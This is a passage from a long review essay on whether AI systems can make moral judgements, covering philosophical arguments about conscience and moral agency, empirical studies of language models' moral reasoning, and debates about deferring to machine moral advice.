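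*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) suggests a different reply, that care is rooted in vulnerability but machines could be vulnerable too. The paper outlines how researchers might build mortal agents that have to maintain themselves, much as an animal has to maintain its temperature. Over a long life among others, such an agent would have to understand their needs as well as its own, and might come to treat their abilities almost as an extension of its own. This is a research proposal, not a result. An agent that helps others because it benefits might stop when it no longer does, which would make it a poor judge of a defendant who has nothing to offer it.

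### Conscience in *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Pope Leo XIV, 2026), the encyclical that brought the dispute to a wider public, connects moral judgement with conscience, responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person. On this account, besides weighing the facts, a judge has to ask herself honestly what she ought to do, accept that the decision is hers, and see the defendant as a person and not just as a risk. A model could list all the right considerations without doing any of these three things.

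Italian uses one word, *coscienza*, for both consciousness and conscience. Czerny (2026), the cardinal who spoke at the encyclical's presentation, singled out the word and connected it with a passage that describes the human being as "embedded in a network of relationships with other living beings". English makes it easier to ask about the two separately. A psychopath seems to have consciousness without much of a conscience. Véliz and the functionalists disagree about whether anything could have a conscience without consciousness.

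Some of the encyclical's account depends on faith. It begins with humanity as God's creation and counts the idea that each person is an image of the Triune God among the foundations of Catholic social teaching. In 1965, the Second Vatican Council described conscience as a place where a person is alone with God and hears his voice. An atheist can't accept that description, but she can agree that judges should examine their motives, answer for their decisions and treat each defendant as a person. Kant defended the last of these without appealing to revelation, arguing that we must never treat people merely as means. *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomes much of what the Pope says, including his call for clear liability, but argues that human uniqueness doesn't need a theological foundation.

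Whether machines could ever meet these requirements depends most on theology. A believer may think that a conscience requires a soul and that only God can give one. This doesn't quite rule machines out, because, as Turing replied to a similar objection in 1950, an all-powerful God could give a soul to anything he saw fit. Someone without these beliefs has no such general reason to exclude machines. She has to ask what conscience and recognition consist of and whether a particular system has them, which leads back to the disputes about understanding and feeling.

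### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders deny that moral agency requires a mind. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they imagine two agents, H and W, that look after hospital patients. Both respond to the patients' condition, can act without prompting and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures one. An observer who knew only this couldn't tell that H is a human and W is a program. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents, because both can do moral good or evil.

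Floridi and Sanders therefore reject Véliz's first premise. Véliz explains that they call an agent accountable for an action if it is the source of the action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentions. W is accountable for the cure but not responsible for it. Véliz objects that identifying a moral agent already involves treating it as responsible, and that acting without human help isn't enough for moral agency, since tornadoes do that. Floridi and Sanders can answer that tornadoes don't learn from their mistakes. Much of this disagreement is about what to call an agent. Their concept is useful to a hospital that needs to know which system to repair or switch off, but it gives no reason to think that W judged that it ought to cure the patient. A machine could be a moral agent in their sense without making moral judgements.

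It also seems possible to make moral judgements without being open to blame, which is a problem for the idea that one requires the other. An eight-year-old can judge that it is unfair to punish a whole class for what one pupil did, although no court would hold her responsible for a crime. Whether someone can be blamed matters more for deciding if they should have authority over others than for deciding if they can make moral judgements.

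Machines might meet part of this requirement. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that distinguish soldiers from civilians are certain to make mistakes, so engineers should make them able to interpret blame and respond to it properly. A language model can already revise a recommendation after criticism. Véliz thinks that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because imprisonment harms only a being that values its freedom. Both may be right, since people can correct a system without punishing it.

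### Would good machines have to judge?

Véliz and Zwitter want people to remain responsible for machines that only behave acceptably. Sparks doesn't think today's systems make moral judgements either, but he argues that acceptable behaviour won't be enough for machines that can help with almost anything. He starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's use of the King Midas story. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then he couldn't eat. A capable machine that pursues any fixed goal may do something just as disastrous, such as jailing every defendant to prevent missed hearings.

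Russell proposes giving the machine no fixed goal except satisfying people's preferences, and making it uncertain what these are, so that it has to learn about them from what people do. Sparks objects that people can prefer terrible things. Majorities have wanted to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and he thinks most people today prefer to treat animals horribly. Russell expects cruel preferences to lose some weight because satisfying them frustrates other people's preferences. Sparks replies that cruel preferences should count for nothing, even if everyone shares them. He concludes that a good general machine must be able to consider whether a goal is right to pursue, even one it has learned from us.

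He doesn't know how to build such a machine, though he sees no reason to think it impossible. In reinforcement learning, an agent's estimate of its future reward is a little like a moral judgement, because it can be accurate or inaccurate and also guides what the agent does. But the agent can't ask whether the reward is worth having. Training a model to predict people's moral verdicts has a similar defect, and might also preserve the mistakes of one time and place.

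Sparks makes a strong case against giving a powerful machine a single goal and leaving it alone, but a less convincing case that the machine itself must make moral judgements. People could review its goals or train it to refuse a wide range of harmful requests, which might be safe enough for a system with limited powers. Sparks could reply that people can't review everything a very capable machine does, and that training on past cases won't cover new ones.

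Sparks accepts that moral judgements can be mistaken, so a machine that could question any goal would also bring a new risk. If it could refuse to help a county put people in jail unjustly, it could also reason wrongly about what is moral and refuse to help release people who ought to go home.

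## What tests of machine moral judgement have found

Researchers have run experiments to find out how particular language models handle hard moral cases, which philosophical argument can't show. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a model trained on people's moral verdicts, and many later researchers also measured a model's success by how far its verdicts agreed with people's. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar survey 69 evaluation papers from 2020 to 2025 and object that such tests give too much weight to verdicts and to the assumption that each case has a known right answer.

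Agreement with people can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose people rate the wrongness of five acts as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10, and a model rates them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The ratings are perfectly correlated, but the model judges every act much more harshly. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues (2025) found this sort of problem in ChatGPT. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) summarises evidence that models can have stable and substantial biases even when their judgements correlate highly with people's.

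### Performance and competence

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed a different approach in *Nature* in February 2026. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, describes the paper with help from one of its authors, the philosopher Joshua May. The paper distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. If the nineteen-year-old ought to go home, a model that recommends releasing him has performed well. It has shown competence only if it does so because of something like his hospital stay, and not because it recommends release for everyone under 20.

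Some philosophers think a moral judge must also have feelings or be open to blame, but competence in this narrower sense is easier to test. It matters in practice because a model that gets familiar cases right for the wrong reasons may get unfamiliar ones wrong.

Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing machine moral judgement. One is that a model may be imitating moral reasoning. Models have been trained on most of the moral puzzles that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary, so a good answer to a well-known puzzle may be a copy of somebody else's. Researchers therefore need new questions that a model will get wrong if it is guessing what people want to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Researchers should also vary the wording and format. In one case, models gave opposite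 answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to pick from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Another difficulty is that a moral judgement can depend on many considerations at once. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but lying to keep a surprise party secret usually isn't, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues want researchers to add and remove relevant and irrelevant details in each question to see which ones change the answer. That can take many questions, because one detail can affect how much another matters. A case with ten details, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions.

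The remaining difficulty is moral pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and areas of life, so an answer that is acceptable in one may not be in another. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Such tests could show whether a model understands a community's standards, but not whether it ought to follow them.

May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be. Each experiment below covers only part of what he and his colleagues propose.

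### Marking a model's reasons

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, tried to assess models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. They collected 1,000 moral dilemmas, and philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each, with 10 to 30 weighted criteria such as whether the answer lists the people affected. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model decides whether it meets each criterion. Even strong models scored only about 60–75%. Chiu and colleagues also found that neither a model's scale nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it would do.

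Zhu and Lazar suspected that these scores were too low. Someone who writes an analysis of a dilemma leaves out many points that she would accept if asked, while the philosophers had tried to list everything that a good answer should include. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models do the philosophers' task, writing marking schemes for 100 of the dilemmas. They then used the marking model to check whether each scheme included the point behind each of the philosophers' criteria.

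| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's scheme | Score for an open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than people had thought. The results for small models make this hard to accept without more evidence. Llama 3.2 3B has only about 3 billion adjustable numbers, and Mistral 7B, a model from 2023, did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even small models may have picked up the considerations that matter in most dilemmas, as Zhu and Lazar think, but the task may also be too easy. A list that mentions honesty, harm, consent and possible alternatives will cover much of what a philosopher would write about almost any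 dilemma, and adding more points doesn't lower a model's score. Marking a model's scheme for one dilemma against the philosophers' scheme for another would help test this. If it still scored 70%, most of the result would come from points that fit every case.

The two columns differ in how they were marked as well as in the task. For the open answers, the marking model checked whether each criterion was met, while for the schemes it checked only for the same underlying point, which is probably easier to find. Because the marker was a language model, it may have counted two phrases as the same point where a philosopher would have seen a difference.

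Zhu and Lazar also blame the philosophers' criteria for the low scores. Some combined several demands, such as requiring a solution to be both suitable and humane. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of 11,450 criteria as too specific under MoReBench's own rules and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but not that the new scores are more accurate, because broader criteria are easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, another small model, now scored 89.0%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 84.2%.

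In a further comparison on 100 dilemmas, points found only in the models' schemes outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' by 2.26 to 1. Most of that lead came from general advice about reasoning, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or separating facts from assumptions. The models added 1,448 points and the philosophers 1,330 in the three categories most clearly about morality: consequences, duties or rights, and the obligations of a role.

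The original task has no human score for comparison. A philosopher's open answer, marked against another philosopher's scheme, might well get 70% too, since philosophers disagree about what matters. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without a human score, nobody can tell whether 60% is better or worse than a person would do. Their results are fairly good evidence that models can list moral considerations, but much weaker evidence that models can weigh them.

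### Finding what matters among irrelevant details

A dilemma written for a test usually contains little irrelevant detail, whereas a real court file might bury a relevant hospital stay under thirty pages about other things. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models can pick out the morally relevant features of a case from irrelevant detail. Zhu and Lazar (Lazar worked on both papers) report that the models reasoned at a human level or better under favourable conditions, but that morally irrelevant factors could shift their judgements in ways that are hard to defend.

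Emotional material unrelated to the case can have the same effect. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which such material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. It would be alarming if a defendant's chance of release depended on whether the judge had just read a sad story about someone else.

People's moral judgements seem to be steadier than models', at least when the emotion is disgust. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined the results of many experiments in which researchers made people feel disgust, for instance with a bad smell, before asking them moral questions. Disgust made their judgements only slightly harsher, and perhaps not at all once Landy and Goodwin allowed for unpublished studies. The experiments on people and models used different materials, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

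Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might write an excellent marking scheme and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. This is a serious limitation for using models in court, where much of the job is working out what matters.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested how models weigh competing considerations. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, to choose between two patients who needed the same kidney. In one experiment, each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. This made eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers ran each model through the pairs 30 times and compared the results with the choices of 289 people.

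People usually gave age the most weight, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, however old or ill. Each of these models put one trait first, and no difference in the other traits could make up for it. Such a rule might be defensible, but a model that follows it is not weighing age against health. Two other versions of Gemini ranked the patients in the same order as people did.

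In another experiment, one of the choices was to flip a coin. The models hardly ever took that option, though people did fairly often. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped a coin more often than the other models, but much less often than people. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference for most models.

The models also disagreed with the majority of people less often than individual people did. Over 14 choices, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for the eight models in the published comparison. But this compares many people with one model that was asked the same questions 60 times, and a single person would probably repeat herself too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model again and again, so it matters whether the model's answers reflect the range of views people hold. That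 is a reason to be careful about using one model everywhere, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks competence, since a competent person may also hold a firm view.

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, correctly predicted 58% of people's other choices before training and 77% after. A decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, got 78% from the same data. Nobody would call the decision tree morally competent, so a similar score can't show that a model is.

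Training got the models to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

### Blame and the patient's own behaviour

More than a year later, three of the same researchers found that models usually opted for a random choice. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, making 19 configurations. Again two patients needed one kidney, but now the main difference was that one had damaged his health by heavy drinking, drug use or smoking, and had since stopped. People gave the kidney to the other patient 67.6% of the time. Models did so 9.4% of the time with reasoning on and 24.7% without it. In most of the remaining cases, the models opted to pick the patient at random.

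Hosseini and colleagues think the scenario explains the difference from the earlier study. The two patients were otherwise alike, and the medical effects of the habit were the same for both options, so only blame distinguished them. The models still chose at random when the option was worded as flipping a coin, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. If Hosseini and colleagues are right, models choose at random when they find no difference that should affect the choice, which is some evidence that they respond to considerations. But the models were also newer, which may explain part of the change.

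The models held the patient responsible for his habit but did not treat that as a reason to deny him a kidney. In a related experiment, they rated his responsibility at 4.43 out of 5 on average, almost the same as people's 4.42. Their agreement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of his behaviour was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

It is consistent to rate a patient as responsible for his illness and then choose between patients at random. A doctor can think a smoker is responsible for his lung cancer and also that it isn't her job to punish him for it. Hosseini and colleagues accept that the models are consistent and that there is no consensus that people are right. When models with reasoning on rated the patient highly responsible and then chose at random, they usually wrote that he was responsible but that fairness required treating both patients equally.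 As with people, though, the reasons a model gives may not be what led to its choice.

The researchers varied whether the patient could have known that his habit was dangerous. This hardly affected people's answers, but the models assigned him much less blame if he had no easy way to find out. Models without reasoning also became less likely to give the kidney to the other patient, doing so 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when he had known the risk. Most people would agree on reflection that it matters whether someone knew what he was doing. If competence means responding to relevant considerations, the models did better than people here, but they would have scored lower for it on a test that measured only agreement with people.

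### Putting wrongs in order

Someone who weighs moral considerations should show a recognisable pattern across many choices. If she thinks act A is worse than act B, and B is worse than C, she should think A is worse than C. Philosophers and economists call this transitivity. If she instead thinks C is worse than A, no set of numbers can represent how wrong she thinks each act is, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

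*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Each question described two wrongs that violated different principles and asked which was worse. The seven principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each model answered six sets of questions that differed in how severe the wrongs were, then answered them again with the two wrongs in the opposite order, which made 12 sets for each model and 60 altogether. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each answer instead of asking the same question many times.

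They used three standards:

- One ranking fits the model's more probable answer for every pair. The models met this in 36 of the 60 sets.
- One ranking fits, and the model gives at least 90% probability to the answer that follows it. They met this in 8 sets.
- The model's answers could come from several rankings, one of which it picks at random each time. They met this in 13 sets.

A model can meet the first standard and still fail the last. Suppose it says that A is worse than B with 90% probability, and that B is worse than C with 90% probability. If it were picking from several rankings, at least 80% of the time it would pick one in which both are true, and A would be worse than C in all of those. A model that says A is worse than C with only 60% probability can't be picking from rankings in this way, even though its more probable answers all fit the ranking A, B, C from worst to best.

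On the first standard, models succeeded 36 times in 60, far more often than chance would predict. Seven principles make 21 pairs, so there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, possible patterns of answers, and only 5,040 of them fit a ranking. A model that answered each pair at random would succeed about once in 416 tries.

But reversing which wrong came first changed the ranking, or the way the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven wrongs, but as the second least bad after the reversal. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, giving the same result in three of its six comparisons. The order of the descriptions is morally irrelevant, so the models clearly failed the kind of test that Haas and colleagues want.

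When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking, with violations of physical care as the worst and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people also rank these two as worst and least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, however, the average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Researchers who looked only at the averages would have wrongly concluded that these three models had settled moral priorities.

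The models had to answer at once, with any reasoning mode off. They might be more consistent if they could think first, as a person might be. The results are therefore evidence about models' immediate answers, and a court would have little reason to make a model answer immediately.

### How people rate machine answers

In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) tested whether people can tell a model's moral reasoning from a person's. They collected yes-or-no answers, with short justifications, to 60 scenarios. Some were everyday choices, such as when to buy a computer, and others were moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one man off a bridge to save five. Half the answers came from 30 people and half from versions of GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. Then 230 other people read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a person or a model had written each one,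 and said whether they agreed with it.

Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for one version of GPT-3.5 and 71% for a later one. Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers shortened the first model's answers and added typing errors, accuracy fell below 60%. Google DeepMind's summary of a later version of the study, *A moral Turing test*, gives similar results: accuracy was always above chance but below 75%.

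Readers agreed with the models more than with people about the most emotionally difficult dilemmas. But they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. Nobody told the readers where the answers came from, though, so some may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. An experiment that randomly labelled answers as human or machine would help separate the two explanations.

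Readers have also responded well to newer models. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues found that people thought a model's moral advice was about as good as an expert's. May told UAB Reporter that many people in recent studies preferred a model's reasoning to the reasoning in *The New York Times*'s Ethicist column.

High ratings are weak evidence of competence, because a model trained on people's ratings is likely to get good ones whether or not it responds to what matters in a case. Readers also usually see only one version of an answer. Someone who reads a thoughtful letter about why the nineteen-year-old should go home can't tell whether the model would have written much the same letter if he had missed his hearing to go to a party, unless she changes the file and asks again. Ratings are some evidence of performance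 if the readers are good judges of moral advice, but readers may mistake a confident tone or a longer answer for better reasoning.

### Would people pass?

People would also fail some of these tests. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people moral dilemmas in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, even though many of the philosophers knew the dilemmas well. People seem to pass the transitivity test under suitable conditions, according to earlier research that Wasson and colleagues cite, but they can reverse their choices when the order or framing changes.

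People may not always reach their verdicts because of the reasons they give, either. In one experiment, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told students about a brother and sister who slept together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and were glad they had. Many students said it was wrong because of the risk of inbreeding or emotional harm. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, they often kept their verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it. They may have been responding to something relevant that they couldn't put into words, but they would have failed a test that required good reasons.

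A single failure therefore can't show that a model is incompetent, since most people sometimes fail too. A perfect score on one kind of test wouldn't show that it is competent either. Marking its reasons could show that it can identify the considerations people think relevant, but a good textbook might list the same ones. Consistent rankings are necessary for weighing wrongs on a single scale, but a program that always rated the longer description as worse would also be consistent. Changing one detail at a time comes closest to testing for competence, because it can show which considerations affect the answer. Even then, researchers have to decide which details ought to matter, and they may disagree about whether a patient's drinking should.

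How a model responds when its mistakes are pointed out is also worth testing. If a colleague shows a judge that she ranked two wrongs differently depending on which came first, she can admit it and work out which ranking she really accepts. Researchers could point out the same inconsistency to a model and see whether it settles on one ranking and keeps to it in new cases. They would need to include some unfounded criticisms, because a model that simply defers to criticism will change its answer even when the criticism is wrong.

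## Relying on a machine's moral advice

Suppose a woman has good evidence that a language model gives better moral answers than she does. She asks it whether eating meat is wrong, it answers yes, and she becomes a vegetarian without asking why. Many people would find this odd even if the answer is right, though they wouldn't object if she took a drug on her doctor's recommendation, and she may know as little about pharmacology as about ethics. Philosophers call her reliance on the model moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because another holds it, without seeing the reasons for it.

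Relying on someone else's moral advice can seem odd even when the adviser is human. In an example from *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, nobody minds that Luc believes Tartu is in Estonia because a geography expert says so, but it seems suspicious that John believes eating meat is permissible because someone he regards as a moral expert says so. Hills (2013) makes the puzzle more precise in *Moral Testimony*. It is fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, which is a question of fact, and to listen to her moral arguments and weigh them. But it seems wrong to accept her moral verdict on her word alone, even when doing so would give you knowledge.

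People who refuse to defer on moral questions usually want to make up their own minds. Denying that there is any moral knowledge to pass on doesn't support this, because if there were none, nobody should hold moral views at all.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Alison Hills's own explanation is that deference can pass on moral knowledge but not moral understanding. To understand why something is wrong, a person must be able to

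- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in her own words;
- get from the reasons to the verdict, and from the verdict to the reasons; and
- do the same in cases that are similar but not identical.

The new vegetarian can do little of this. Eating meat might be wrong because animals suffer, because farming them damages the climate, or because killing them is wrong in itself. These reasons have different implications for oysters, which may feel nothing, and for a deer killed by a car. Since she knows only the verdict, she has to go back to the model for each new case. Hills compares understanding to know-how. People get know-how mostly through practice, and few learn to swim, for example, from a description.

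Hills also thinks good action needs understanding. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a shopkeeper who does it only because somebody told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he doesn't act for the reasons that make it right, so she denies that his action has moral worth.

Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes medicine on her doctor's word seems to do the right thing for a good reason, and someone who acts on reliable moral advice may do the same. Paulina Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that Hills's list of abilities is too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from their own experience. A man who has been homeless may understand very well why it is wrong to sneer at beggars, but explain it badly.

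Even if Hills is right about understanding, it doesn't follow that people should refuse to defer. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) points out that relying on testimony may be less than ideal but still no worse than ignoring it. The vegetarian who ignores the model and thinks for herself may end up with neither understanding nor a correct view. If she accepts its answer, she can still work out the reasons later.

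Refusing to defer can also harm other people. In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that everyone ought to minimise the risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes makes deferring to an expert a duty. Suppose a bail judge knows that she wrongs one defendant in five when she relies on her own moral views, and would wrong one in ten if she followed a wiser colleague. If she decides a hundred cases by herself, she wrongs ten more defendants in order to exercise her own moral understanding, which seems a selfish way to pursue virtue.

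Karen Jones's example of Peter, which Hills discusses, is less extreme. Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases, and Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist. Pearlman and Williams go further in *Why You Ought to Defer*, arguing that people normally have a duty to defer to members of marginalised groups who testify about their own experience. This argument gives little support to the authority of a language model, which has only read about such experience, and if anything is a reason to ask the people concerned.

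Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Her account therefore gives the vegetarian a good reason to want more than a verdict, though that would be a poor reason for the judge to reject a correct one.

### Finding the expert

Sarah McGrath raised a different difficulty in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) and *Skepticism about moral expertise as a puzzle for moral realism* (2011). People can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the next day's weather, but they can check a supposed moral expert's verdicts only against other moral verdicts, including their own. This would explain the suspicion of John without a special theory of virtue. The suspicion is a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If such facts exist, we would expect some people to be better at finding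 them and others to defer to those people.

A little arithmetic shows how serious the problem is. Suppose the woman and the model answer the same yes-or-no moral questions. She is right with probability *a*, the model is right with probability *m*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

If they agree 74% of the time, she could be right 80% of the time and the model 90%, or the other way round. Swapping their accuracies always gives the same rate of agreement, so she can't tell from that rate which of them to trust, however many questions they answer. In practice their mistakes won't be independent, because the model learned from people who share many of her prejudices, and that makes agreement even less informative. If she were comparing two doctors, she could count how many of each doctor's patients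 recovered.

Hills replies that you only need someone with the experience and good judgement to be right about the question at hand, not an expert who is always right, and that most people know somebody like that. She adds that doubts about who is reliable apply just as much to your own judgement, so they can't explain why people think it important to work the answer out for themselves.

Some partial checks are also possible. An adviser who thinks torturing people for fun is acceptable is no expert, and neither is one whose ranking of two wrongs depends on which comes first, as often happened when Wasson and colleagues tested language models. But these checks are better for ruling out bad advisers than for identifying good ones. A model could pass all of them and still be wrong about meat. The example assumed the woman had evidence that the model is better than she is, but such evidence would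 be hard to get. The bail judge has the same problem with her wiser colleague.

### What is different about a machine

A language model will nearly always explain its answer if asked. If the woman follows its argument about suffering, tests it on the case of oysters and is persuaded, she has taken advice without deferring, and Hills has no objection. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony can itself be a source of moral understanding when speaker and hearer cooperate, rather than the hearer deferring to the speaker. A model has some advantages over a busy friend, because it will answer a twentieth follow-up question and make the best case for the other side.

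People may not use the reasons, though. *Justification optional* reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,269 people, who accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons than when it didn't. The same was true of advice the researchers attributed to a human, so the result isn't specific to chatbots. Perhaps people facing a dilemma mostly want somebody to end it. Users may still defer to a model that gives reasons.

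Models also advise millions of people at once. Suppose a thousand people each consult a different friend about the same question, and each friend has an 80% chance of being right. About 200 people will get the wrong answer. If all thousand consult one model that is right 80% of the time and answers everyone alike, the expected number of wrong answers is still 200, but there is a 20% chance that everyone gets the wrong answer. The friends' mistakes are easier to correct, because someone with the wrong answer will keep meeting people who disagree with her.

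Finally, a company chose what to train the model to value. A friend's values come from somewhere too, but a company can change a model's values overnight for thousands of people, and it has a financial interest in the conversation that a friend usually lacks. Someone who defers to a model is therefore relying partly on its developer, whose moral judgement is even harder to check. Developers can publish the principles they train for, which helps users who read them and disagree, but doesn't show whether the training worked.

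### The Wharton experiment

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) studied how people feel about getting moral advice from a machine. They took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4, a model from 2023, answer them in his style. In a pilot with 187 people, including academics and clergy, participants who didn't know the sources rated Appiah's and GPT-4's advice as about equally useful. When they had to choose, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time.

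For the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 642 people to three groups and gave each person five dilemmas.

| What the group saw | What the researchers asked | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | Which is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

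The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may not mean that people warm to AI once they see what it can do, because the question changed as well. Someone who would rather hear from a person may still admit that the machine's answer is more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge this. Each group also contained different people, so the experiment didn't observe anyone's attitude changing, although Penn Today's July 2026 article on the study, *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, describes participants who were resistant at first and became more accepting.

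The comparison between the last two groups is cleaner, since they read the same advice and answered the same question. The model did about seven percentage points worse when the sources were named. Meincke and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but it needn't be irrational. A reader who can assess all of an argument shouldn't care who wrote it, but she should if she is partly trusting the author to have noticed what she would miss. They suggest that organisations might let people read advice before learning its source, while warning that this could be manipulative. That order would suit people who want to weigh the arguments, but anyone who is going to defer to the advice needs to know the source first.

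In four of the twenty dilemmas, people who had read both Appiah's and GPT-4's answers favoured AI less than people who had read neither. These were less emotional cases, such as whether to move beach gear left unattended, and Appiah had given clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

### Whether the advice changes people's views

The Wharton participants said which advice they found useful, but not what they believed afterwards. Other experiments suggest that advisers can influence people who don't much trust them. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, yet tended to shift their moral judgements towards the AI's advice. The shift was larger when the advice was deontological, meaning it appealed to duties or rights rather than the best overall outcome. This fits the research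 described in the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, which found that people expect AI to favour the best overall outcome and trust it less when it does.

Moral advice from a machine can influence people without improving their judgement. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice still influenced readers, who underestimated its effect on them.

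If everyone gets the same advice and shifts towards it, their views become more alike. Suppose each person rates an act on a scale from 0 to 10 and then moves a fifth of the way towards the model's rating of 5. Someone at 0 moves to 1 and someone at 10 moves to 9, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 8. According to Penn Today, Appiah thinks GPT-4 did well partly because its broad training had let it find a "cultural average". An average may be a sensible guide on beach gear, but people with unusual views would have to move furthest to reach it, and they have sometimes been right, as were those who opposed slavery in the many past societies that generally accepted it.

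However, models don't give everyone the same advice. Their answers vary with the wording of the question, and a model that tends to agree with whoever is asking would reinforce people's differences. Experiments on single judgements can't show whether models make people's views more or less alike overall. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and see whether their views converge, including on questions they never asked a model about.

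### Whether people lose the ability to judge

Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms* (2022), worry that people who rely on calculation will lose the capacity for judgement. They draw on Brian Cantwell Smith's distinction between reckoning and judgement and on the philosopher John Dewey. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Judgement works out which values matter in a particular situation, and requires imagination and empathy.
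2. Reckoning takes its values and goals as given before it starts.
3. The way people make decisions gradually changes their morality, as well as the other way round.
4. People increasingly mistake reckoning for judgement and let it take over their decisions.
5. So their morality will come to resemble reckoning, and they will unlearn how to judge.

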